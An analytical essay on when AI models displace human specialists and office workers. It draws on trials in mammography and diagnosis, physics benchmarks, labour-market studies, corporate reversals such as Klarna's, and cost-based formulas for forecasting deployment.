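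Software companies' shares fell in 2026, but share prices depend on expected profits, so they can fall a long way before any customer leaves. A common formula for a company's value is its yearly profit divided by (r − g), where r is the return investors want and g is the profit growth rate they expect. If a company's yearly profit is $100 million and investors want a 10% return, lowering their growth forecast from 6% to 4% reduces its value by a third, from $2.5 billion to about $1.7 billion.

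Revenue, by contrast, reacts late. Suppose customers sign three-year contracts and a third come up for renewal each year. If the renewal rate drops from 95% to 80%, the vendor's revenue after the first round of renewals is only about 5% lower than it would have been. Steady revenue in the year after a fall in share prices is therefore weak evidence that investors were wrong.

Renewals and cancellations are better evidence, but they can mislead too. The customer that cut its users from 500 to 200 would still count as a renewal, although the vendor had lost 60% of the income. A customer that cancels may have switched to a rival vendor for reasons unrelated to AI. The most useful evidence is how much last year's customers pay this year and where the ones who left went. It is more reliable than predictions from software vendors or AI developers, who are both trying to sell to the same customers.

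## When general models displace human specialists

In factories, people mostly kept the work that was low in volume, high in variety or costly to get wrong. Dedicated machines took over little of the first two kinds. Nobody would build a transfer line, like those used for engine blocks, to make 250 aircraft brackets, so machinists kept that work. CNC machines later took over some of it, but somebody still had to program and set up each job.

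A general model needs much less setting up. A lawyer can type in a one-off question in a minute, so a single use can be enough to justify the effort. Variety in the work also protects specialists less than it did. Narrow software fails on cases its designers didn't foresee, but a general model has usually been trained on text about something similar. The remaining obstacle to replacing specialists is the harm that mistakes can cause, and in many specialist jobs the unusual cases are also the dangerous ones. In medicine, narrow AI, general AI and specialists now compete for some of the same tasks.

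### A narrow model that helps radiologists

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this double reading or screening with AI support. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the AI sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

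| | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after a clear screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The second row shows interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed or that appeared soon afterwards. They were 12% less common with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its main aim.

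Most of the improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, not from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had had 11 fewer interval cancers but still only 262 cancers found at screening, the share found at screening would have been 76%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to do harm, or the next screening might have caught them in time. But the improvement was in invasive cancers, not the earliest, non-invasive kind, so this is less of a worry.

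Interim results showed that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%. Double reading takes two readings per woman, so this left about 1.12, with a second radiologist looking at only about one examination in eight. As long as one radiologist reads every examination, the saving can't exceed 50%, so the trial had already achieved most of the saving possible this way. To save much more, a hospital would have to let the AI clear some women without a radiologist.

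Gommers said that the study does not support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each image. This is true, but it follows from the trial's design. No woman had her mammogram read by AI alone, so the trial can't show whether the remaining radiologist is necessary.

If AI took over more of the reading, radiologists would still have other work, such as advising other doctors and performing biopsies. Deena Mousa, writing in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025, described a study in which radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI cut reading time by 44% across all images, it would free about 16% of a radiologist's time. Mousa also reported that American programmes offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology that year, after a decade in which AI tools for reading scans had multiplied.

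### General models that diagnose difficult cases

Microsoft's MAI-DxO is designed to do a larger part of a doctor's work. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI takes in all a patient's symptoms and test results at once. MAI-DxO instead uses an "orchestrator" to run a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel chooses questions for the patient, orders tests, and revises its list of suspected diseases as results come in.

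The test it took, SDBench, works in the same step-by-step way. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, built it from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI starts with a short summary and has to request everything else from a separate AI model, which has the full file and reveals only what is requested. The test also adds up what the examinations would cost.

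EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the results that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026:

| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with references | Physicians without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. A version designed to save money on tests still got 81% of the hard cases right.

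The comparison on the hard cases is slightly unfair to the physicians. Journals publish such cases because they puzzled the hospitals that treated them, and a general physician would normally call in specialists. Microsoft compared its system with physicians working alone, so it may not lead a good hospital team by as much as 47 points. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, so the 33-point lead there is harder to attribute to an unfair comparison.

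The AI was much better than the doctors it was compared with at choosing questions and naming the disease from written findings. But a doctor had already done part of the work in the simulation. If the file mentions an enlarged spleen, a doctor has felt the patient's abdomen and recognised it. A real patient may also forget a symptom or be embarrassed to mention it. After the diagnosis, someone has to explain it, agree on a treatment and notice if it isn't working. SDBench doesn't test any of this, and EconoTimes points out that the scores don't show whether patients would do better.

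HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) summarises a study by Rao and colleagues at Harvard, in which language models were accurate on final diagnoses but weaker at listing the diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. Doctors need that list early on, because a less likely explanation may be dangerous even when the most likely one is harmless.

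Hospitals might give AI to doctors in the hope of combining their strengths, but *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports mixed evidence so far. In one randomised study, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the first result is evidence against assuming that a person with a model must do better than the model alone. If doctors overrule good advice about as often as they correct bad advice, their review adds cost but does not make diagnoses more accurate.

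Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The study should show how much of MAI-DxO's lead over physicians remains when nobody has written up the findings in advance.

### Physics calculations for less than $3

Mistakes in theoretical physics don't harm patients, and an answer is often simply right or wrong. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from physicists, drawn from current research. Most of them adapt a known calculation to a new case. One is to find the four-dimensional equivalent of a published result about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime. This took an author of the original paper about a day, and the researchers estimate that the few other people able to do it would have needed several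 days.

The agents received the problem without hints, and could search the web and write their own programs. The table shows how each did, with the total cost at standard per-token prices divided by 50. The figure for GLM 5.3 is higher than what the researchers paid, because they used a subscription, which cost $180 for this test and a second run without web search combined.

| Agent's model | Problems solved | Cost per problem |
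|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | $0.75 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | $6.23 |

The problems come from eleven areas of physics, and Chandra and colleagues don't believe any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. In a factory, this would be production in lots of one, the low-volume, high-variety corner of the chart where people used to be safest. If an expert's day costs $480, Astra did the same work for about 1/200 of the price.

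The researchers at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found that Astra had been right each time and the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors. A company that checked a model's work against a specialist's would have rejected these correct answers.

The cheap models also look better than they are if one ignores the cost of checking their answers. DeepSeek's model cost $1.39 per correct answer, compared with $2.37 for Astra, but it got 23 problems wrong, and only someone who understands the physics can tell which 23. If an expert needs two hours to check a calculation, the check costs $120, about fifty times what Astra costs per correct answer. So the specialist is now the main expense, even when a model does the calculation.

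Physicists also still choose what to calculate. In the researchers' experience, agents that have to invent problems focus on details that people find uninteresting, and they are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that other physicists' experiences may differ. Problems like those in the test used to be suitable first projects for graduate students, who learned the methods and got an original result. The researchers think such problems are now suitable only as exercises.

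*FrontierPhysics* (2026) tests agents on physics research from beginning to end, so it shows roughly what larger pieces of work cost. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort averaged $26.91 and 1.7 hours per task, although the most expensive 5% of runs cost more than $90. The average cost is over eleven times that of a TheoPhysEval problem but less than a specialist paid $60 an hour earns in half an hour.

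When one stage of research takes this little effort, the others make up more of the total. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and only about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages such as testing and checking.

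Suppose a project takes three weeks of calculation and seven weeks of experiments. Even if AI reduces the calculation time to nothing, the laboratory can finish only 43% more projects a year. More ideas then just lengthen the queue for experiments, like faster cutting in a factory where parts are already waiting for a carrier. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, called the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for science funders and policymakers. Good experimentalists may therefore become more valuable, and people who mainly did calculations for others less valuable.

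### Why replacing a task can create or destroy jobs

Employers can automate one of the tasks in a job without replacing the whole job. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) describes an AI tool at Morgan Stanley that writes up client meetings. Work that took a financial adviser thirty minutes now takes seconds, and the advisers spend more time with clients. Hasan and colleagues expect cheap general-purpose thinking to reduce the value of what it replaces, such as routine writing, and raise the value of what it complements, such as client relationships, good data and oversight.

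Whether the bank then needs more advisers or fewer depends on how many more customers want advice when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, written ε. If ε is 2, a 1% fall in price increases the quantity sold by about 2%. Suppose AI takes over a share s of the hours in each piece of work at almost no cost, and competition passes the whole saving on to customers. The price falls to (1 − s) of its old level, the quantity sold rises by a factor of (1 − s)^(−ε), and the total hours that people work change by a factor of

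(1 − s)^(1 − ε)

| Share of each piece of work that AI does | Hours worked if ε = 0.5 | If ε = 1 | If ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −16% | no change | +43% |
| 60% | −37% | no change | +150% |
| 90% | −68% | no change | +900% |
| 100% | −100% | −100% | −100% |

The last column shows why a growing profession isn't necessarily safe. Where demand is elastic, each improvement in the AI creates more work for specialists, until one lets customers do without them. The 900% is unrealistic, since ε would fall long before people bought a hundred times as much legal advice. But a specialist who has become busier every year as AI has done more of the work could reasonably but wrongly conclude that this will continue.

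The effect on specialists also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. In the 2025 paper *Expertise*, the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson compare two jobs that lost routine tasks to computers. Accounting clerks lost mainly the simple parts of their job, so the remaining work required more expertise. Their wages rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost the more expert parts, so more people could do the job, and their numbers rose while their wages fell. By this reasoning, a model that takes over a lawyer's form-filling could have the opposite effect on lawyers' pay from one that takes over the lawyer's judgement, even if both save the same number of hours.

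### What has happened to employment so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. It uses monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to the least exposed ones. Employment of software developers of that age was nearly 20% below its peak by July 2025. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work, and did not appear where they mostly used it to help with work.

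Technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, which could explain much of this without AI. The researchers tried to rule out this explanation by comparing occupations within the same firm in the same month, so that anything that hit the whole firm would cancel out. They also found the pattern when they left out technology firms. These checks don't fully rule it out, because a firm that is short of money may cut its junior programmers before its junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

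For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including programmers, accountants, journalists and customer support staff, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots at work saved about 3% of their time on average, but their earnings and hours did not change. The data were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 1% on either.

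These two results conflict less than the headlines suggested. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 make up 8% of an occupation. If their employment falls by 13% and nobody else's changes, the occupation shrinks by about 1%, which would barely show in an average across all ages. The Danish study also looked mainly at people who already had jobs, so it would mostly miss graduates whom nobody hired. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard, followed about 285,000 American firms and found that those adopting generative AI employed fewer junior workers afterwards, mostly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

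The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of occupations in the US had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than during earlier waves of new technology. This is evidence against a large effect on total employment by then, but not against a large effect on one age group in a few occupations.

Studies of single occupations are more informative about the mechanism:

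- Translators had to compete with a free narrow tool long before they faced general models. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared 695 American local labour markets from 2010 to 2023. Where the use of Google Translate grew by one percentage point more, the employment of translators grew by about 0.7 points less. They estimate that the profession would otherwise have gained some 28,000 more jobs.
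- In customer service, Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 support agents at one software company for *Generative AI at Work* (2025). An AI assistant that suggested replies raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. New and less skilled agents gained most, and the best agents hardly at all.

AI helped beginners most in customer service, yet young support workers were among those losing ground in the payroll data. Both results can hold because if a new agent with AI does 30% more work and the number of customer complaints stays the same, the company needs fewer agents. Customers don't have more problems just because answers cost less, so ε is close to zero. Demand for software may be far more elastic, which would make programmers' long-term prospects better than the fall in junior hiring suggests.

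All of these records end in 2025 or earlier, and most cover chatbots that answered one question at a time. They contain little evidence about agents that can work for a day without help. Hiring also reacts slowly, because employers sign contracts and train people before they know what the next model can do.

### Companies that brought people back

Some employers have got rid of workers whose task was automated, then found that the task was only part of the job. In early 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in a month, the workload of 700 agents. Hasan and colleagues report that Klarna expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit. At that workload, each agent would have handled about 3,300 conversations a month, or roughly one every three minutes of the working day. Unless agents handled several at once,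 most of those conversations must have been very simple.

In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the chatbot, which it said later that year was doing the work of about 850 agents. Klarna seems to have been right that the chatbot could handle easy conversations, but to have overestimated how many of the harder ones it could handle without people.

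Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its job cuts faster. In July 2025 it announced it was cutting 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The union objected that calls were increasing and that managers had to answer the phone. In August the bank admitted the jobs had not been redundant, apologised, and offered the staff their jobs back. Neither case proves much about AI in general, since companies that are pleased with their cuts have no reason to announce it. But both companies could count the calls their AI answered and still misjudged how many people they needed.

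### A model of when companies should substitute AI for people

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, July 2026) models this choice mathematically. A company has a task that several people and AI agents, at different levels of a hierarchy, could do. It wants to minimise cost, including the cost of risk. The principle is that moving the task from a person to an AI lowers this cost exactly when the AI's risk-adjusted cost is lower than the person's.

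Put like that, it is close to a definition, so the interest lies in what the costs include. In simplified form:

AI: cost per task = F / D + o + k + risk

Person: cost per task = base pay + cost of skill + risk

F is the fixed cost of developing the system, D is the number of times the company deploys it, o is the running cost, and k is the extra cost of greater capability. For AI, risk covers unreliable results, breaches of rules and damage to the company's reputation. For people, it covers mistakes, absence and staff leaving.

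Suppose F is $20,000, o and k add up to $10, and the AI's risk costs $25 per task. A person costs $55 per task, including risk. The AI and the person cost the same at 1,000 deployments. At 1,001, the company should give everything to the AI, because the model always assigns a task to whichever is cheaper, however small the difference. This is how Banerjee and colleagues get sudden shifts from people to AI.

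Real tasks vary more than this. Suppose the AI's risk is spread evenly between $5 and $45 per case, rather than being $25 on every case, and the company can tell in advance which cases are risky. The AI should then get half of the cases at 1,000 deployments and three-quarters at 2,000. The change is gradual, and people keep the riskier cases, much as the high-risk mammograms in Sweden went to two radiologists. Banerjee and colleagues also point out that people and AI can both keep a role when risks differ between tasks.

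Their predictions about which workers AI will replace also assume that an additional unit of capability costs no more from an AI than an additional unit of skill costs from a person. They describe this as an assumption, not a law. The physics tests offer a partial check. In TheoPhysEval, moving from DeepSeek's model to Astra added $1.58 per problem and nearly doubled the number solved. No employer could make a comparable improvement in staff for $1.58. Astra also beat Opus at half the cost, so a better model was not always more expensive.

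The assumption is weaker for short tasks. On Artificial Analysis's index, Fable 5.2 costs $26.40 more per task than Muse Ember. If a specialist earns $30 an hour more than a generalist, the specialist's extra pay reaches $26.40 after 53 minutes. For a task that takes a person less time than that, the better model adds more to the cost than the better person does. Running a single model at higher effort can also be expensive. In *FrontierPhysics*, raising GPT-5.6 Sol to its highest effort setting increased its average cost from $2.79 to $10.35.

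The cost of checking AI output is a bigger problem for the assumption than the price of tokens. Harder tasks usually need better-paid reviewers. A fifteen-minute review costs $15 at $60 an hour and $75 at $300 an hour, and $75 is more than any of the AI models in these tests costs on an average task. The model treats risk as fixed and doesn't calculate how much a company should spend on monitoring. When review is included, the cost of using a more capable AI on harder work rises with the specialist's wage. This gives some protection to specialists whose work is hard to check, but not to those whose work a computer can check.

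Banerjee and colleagues also prove that once giving a task entirely to AI is the cheapest choice, no other choice later becomes cheaper. The proof assumes that the AI's risk-adjusted cost never rises, that the cost of people stays the same and that switching between them costs almost nothing. Klarna's chatbot did not get worse between 2024 and 2025, but the company reversed its decision because its estimate of what poor service was costing went up. Switching back also costs money, because an employer that has let its specialists go has to find and train new ones, and there may be few to find if every firm in the industry has stopped hiring beginners.

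## What this implies for forecasts of AI deployment

A forecast for one task needs two dates, the date when a model with a human reviewer becomes cheaper than a person and the later date when the employer can do without the reviewer. An employer can estimate both from the yearly volume and variety of the work, the cost of an error, the cost of checking, the changeover work, and how fast the model is getting cheaper and better.

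### The method

The calculation combines the break-even formula with the cost of checking. Let Q be the number of tasks a year and S the yearly cost of connecting the model to the work, testing it and adapting it when the work changes. A person costs H per task, including the cost of the person's own mistakes. The model costs m per task and a review costs v. As in the earlier formula for checking, d is the share of bad results that the reviewer catches, and L is the cost of each one that gets through. The model with a reviewer is cheaper than the person if the model's failure rate is below

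(H − S/Q − m − v) / (dH + (1 − d)L)

The employer can save more by dropping the reviewer once the failure rate is below

v / (d(L − H))

because each review costs v and saves L − H whenever it catches a bad result. (This assumes that a missed error costs more than redoing the task.)

Variety matters in two places. More kinds of work need more connections and tests, which raises S, and unusual cases raise the failure rate.

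To get dates, the forecaster also has to assume how fast the model improves. It helps to use the odds of failure, the number of failures per success, because a failure rate near 100% can hardly fall by half as easily as one near 2%. A model that fails 60% of the time has odds of 1.5. If the odds halve every year, the waiting time in years is

log₂ (odds today / odds at the threshold)

### Invoices, contracts and broken machines

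Three tasks serve as examples. A clerk matches suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and delivery records. A lawyer compares suppliers' contracts with the company's standard terms. A technician uses error codes and photographs to diagnose a fault in a customer's packaging machine before anyone drives out to repair it. All the numbers are assumptions.

| | Invoice matching | Contract review | Fault diagnosis |
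|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks a year | 200,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Set-up, tests and changes, per year | $40,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Person's cost per task, with mistakes | $2.40 | $400 | $120 |
| Model's cost per task | $0.02 | $5 | $2 |
| Cost of a review | $0.25 | $225 | $10 |
| Bad results the reviewer catches | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Cost of a missed error | $40 | $5,000 | $300 |
| Model's failure rate today | 5% | 50% | 60% |

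Reviewing a contract is expensive because the lawyer has to read most of it again. A second technician can check a diagnosis in ten minutes but will miss half of the wrong ones, and each missed error leads to a wasted trip. The company services 100 models of machine and spends $500 a year per model keeping the manuals and old cases in order.

| | Invoice matching | Contract review | Fault diagnosis |
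|---|---|---|---|
| Model with reviewer is cheaper below a failure rate of | 31% | 16% | 40% |
| Years until then | already there | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Reviewer is no longer worthwhile below | 0.7% | 5.4% | 11% |
| Years until then | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| **If reviews cost a tenth as much:** | | | |
| Years until model with reviewer is cheaper | already there | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Years until reviewer is no longer worthwhile | 6.2 | 7.5 | 7.1 |

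The company switches to AI for invoice matching first, then fault diagnosis, then contract review. If checking the AI's work becomes cheap, contract review moves ahead of fault diagnosis, even though the model is no better at reading contracts. The company also keeps the reviewer more than three years longer, because a cheap review is worth keeping even when it rarely finds anything.

The cheaper check has to catch as many bad results as the expensive one, though. If the lawyer saves time by looking only at the clauses the model flagged, and so catches 70% of the bad results instead of 90%, the waiting time for contracts is 2.1 years. The company then loses most of the benefit of the cheaper review.

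These dates are much less certain than the decimals suggest. If the odds of failure take two years to halve instead of one, every waiting time doubles. If the model fails on 30% of contracts today instead of 50%, contract review crosses in 1.1 years instead of 2.4. A trial on the company's own contracts would therefore greatly improve the forecast.

For the hands-on part of the repair, however, the forecast depends on the price of the hardware. Suppose a technician's three-hour visit costs $180, and a robot that could do the work costs $100,000 a year, including its van and support. If the robot makes 500 visits a year, each one costs $200. The top line of the formula is then negative, so the robot would not be worth buying even if it never failed.

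### How fast is AI getting cheaper?

Estimates of how fast the price of AI is falling vary widely. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report summarised in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by a factor of 13 a year. Just after a model first reaches the score, it falls by a factor of 75 a year, slowing to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later.

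*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimated that the posted price per token for models of constant ability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, and did not fall at all in the last seven months of that period. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) used a similar method and found a fall of 71% a year.

These studies measure different things. Epoch's figure is for a buyer who needs a fixed score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Zhu's index covers models across the whole range of ability, and its margin of error is wide (roughly 10% to 59% a year). Zhu also found no clear fall in the price per completed task. But Zhu had to apply token counts from the summer of 2026 to earlier months, and the result covers only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest prices in Epoch's data, so it can't show that Epoch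 is wrong.

The studies of token prices agree that existing models hardly get cheaper. Zhu estimates that the posted price of a given model fell by about 7% a year, and that nearly all of the improvement came when new models entered the market. A company gets the lower price only if it switches models, which is a changeover. In the contract example, the company spends $5,000 a year on the model, so a 40% price cut would save $2,000 a year, but having a lawyer check the new model's work on just 50 contracts would cost $11,250.

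Buyers also seem to use much of the improvement to get better models instead of smaller bills. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* reports that the average price buyers paid per token fell by only 17% a year.

For many tasks, this disagreement about prices makes little difference. If the model in the contract example became 13 times cheaper, the failure rate the company could accept would rise only from 16.3% to 16.8%, because the lawyer's time is the main expense. But the disagreement matters a great deal for long tasks that a computer can check. Suppose an agent costs $26.54 a task, as Fable 5.2 does on Artificial Analysis's index, a perfect check costs $5, and a person would charge $30. At that price, the agent isn't worth using even if it never fails. After a 40% price cut, it is worth using if it fails less than 30% of the time. After a thirteenfold cut, it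 is worth using if it fails less than 77% of the time.

### A capability date is not a deployment date

The best-known AI forecasts are about capability, or when a system will first be able to do something. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events). The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

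The question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and if so, when. Both groups gave a median probability of 80%. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. The experts gave a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. Multiplying the experts' chances by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

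AI could replace office workers before or after the milestone forecast for 2050. A system that costs five times as much as a person meets the milestone's definition, but few employers would use it for routine work, so deployment could come later. But the milestone also requires success in every non-physical occupation, so the hardest one determines the date. Employers could automate most invoices, contracts and customer calls decades before an AI can match the best judges or negotiators.

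The panel may also be too cautious about the near future. Its median forecasts were that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3 to 4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. This result covers one kind of work, so it is weak evidence about how long the hardest occupations will take to automate.

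### Why slow deployment can suddenly speed up

Suppose a company has 100 kinds of office task, and the failure rate of general models halves every year. The table shows how many tasks are worth giving to a model, both when their thresholds are spread out and when most of the thresholds lie between 4% and 8%.

| Model's failure rate | Tasks worth automating, thresholds spread out | Tasks worth automating, thresholds bunched |
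|---|---|---|
| 32% | 20 | 5 |
| 16% | 40 | 10 |
| 8% | 60 | 15 |
| 4% | 80 | 95 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 |

The model improves at the same rate in both columns. With bunched thresholds, someone tracking only deployment would see small gains for two years and then a jump from 15 tasks to 95 in the third.

Tasks that share an obstacle tend to become worth automating at the same time. Suppose a company would have to spend $100,000 a year to give agents safe access to its records, and automating each kind of task would then save $8,000 a year. Automating twelve kinds of task would save only $96,000, so the company automates none of them. With a thirteenth, the savings would rise to $104,000, and automating all thirteen would be worthwhile. The same could happen across an industry if an insurer agreed to cover agents' mistakes or a regulator allowed agents to approve payments.

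A better general model can improve a company's work on invoices, contracts and customer letters in the same week. Factories had fewer of these shared improvements, because a better lathe did not improve the presses.

Employers won't all act as soon as automating a task becomes worthwhile. If they take between one and five years to respond, a sudden jump in the number of tasks worth automating will produce four years of rapid growth in deployment. Slow deployment isn't evidence that a jump is coming, because a technology that will always be a niche also spreads slowly. The 1987 survey's forecast that factories of the future would become widespread was wrong because it extrapolated from a count of installations. Forecasters would do better to estimate how close tasks are to being worth automating, using failure rates and review costs from trials, including abandoned ones.

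### Current measures of adoption and productivity

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used some form of AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The US Census Bureau found in the autumn of 2025 that about 10% of firms had recently used AI to produce goods or services. Changing the question to cover any business function raised the figure to about 17%, almost as large an increase as a year or two of growth.

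These surveys show how many firms have started using AI, but not how much work it does. A firm that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts the same as one that has agents running its accounts. Surveys of individuals are a little more informative, and Stewart reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. But even daily use doesn't show whether an employer has reorganised any work around AI.

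Computing capacity limits how much work AI agents could do. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, Epoch AI, November 2026) combines chip sales with measurements of how well the chips run agents. It finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) calculates that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. These agents could easily work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now. The estimate is based on projected shipments of memory chips, and delays in building data centres could make the actual number lower.

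There may not be enough useful work for that many agents, even if there is capacity to run them. If capacity grows 4.6 times and agents use three times as many tokens per task, they can do only about 1.5 times as many tasks. Customers do seem to want the capacity. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A shortage might help explain why Zhu's price index stopped falling in 2026. If it continues, it would hardly affect tasks with expensive reviews, but long agent tasks with cheap checks could reach their thresholds later than Epoch's price trend implies.

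Output per hour should eventually show whether AI lets the economy produce more with the same labour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* first estimated that American output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 2.4% on 8 December. That is close to the averages of 2.3% a year since late 2019 and 2.2% since 1947.

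One quarter is too short to establish a trend. Growth in the third quarter was at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, but the first estimate was 3.6%. Output per hour in manufacturing fell by 0.1% over the year.

These figures are strong evidence that AI had not transformed the whole economy by September 2026, but weak evidence against a smaller effect. If AI let people produce 5% more during a quarter of all working hours, and this gain arrived over three years, it would add about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That is only slightly more than the 0.3 points by which the bureau revised its yearly figure. Productivity statistics also can't show what is about to happen, because the company with twelve suitable tasks adds nothing to them until it finds a thirteenth.

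### Do people or capabilities set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the pace of this transformation more than progress in capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They don't treat such delays as fixed, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

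*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, notes that factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners changed the layout of whole buildings to suit electric motors. The essay argues that use lags behind invention by decades in fields where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a sepsis prediction tool from the medical records company Epic, which did far worse in hospitals than in the company's own tests.

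Others think that sufficiently capable agents would remove most of the delay. In a December 2025 essay, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI workers as able as people would spread through companies very quickly, because they could read all of a company's messages and documents within minutes and share what they learned with each other. He therefore sees talk of slow diffusion as an excuse for what the models still can't do. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that fitting today's models into a business takes a lot of tedious work, but that a "drop-in remote worker" would need little more than a new employee does. Companies might still be fitting in the older models when it arrived, so the economic effect could come as a jump.

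Kapoor and colleagues call the view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles "technological determinism", and link to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as an example. Amodei's position is milder than that label suggests. He accepts that experiments, laws and human habits will hold AI back at first, and expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time.

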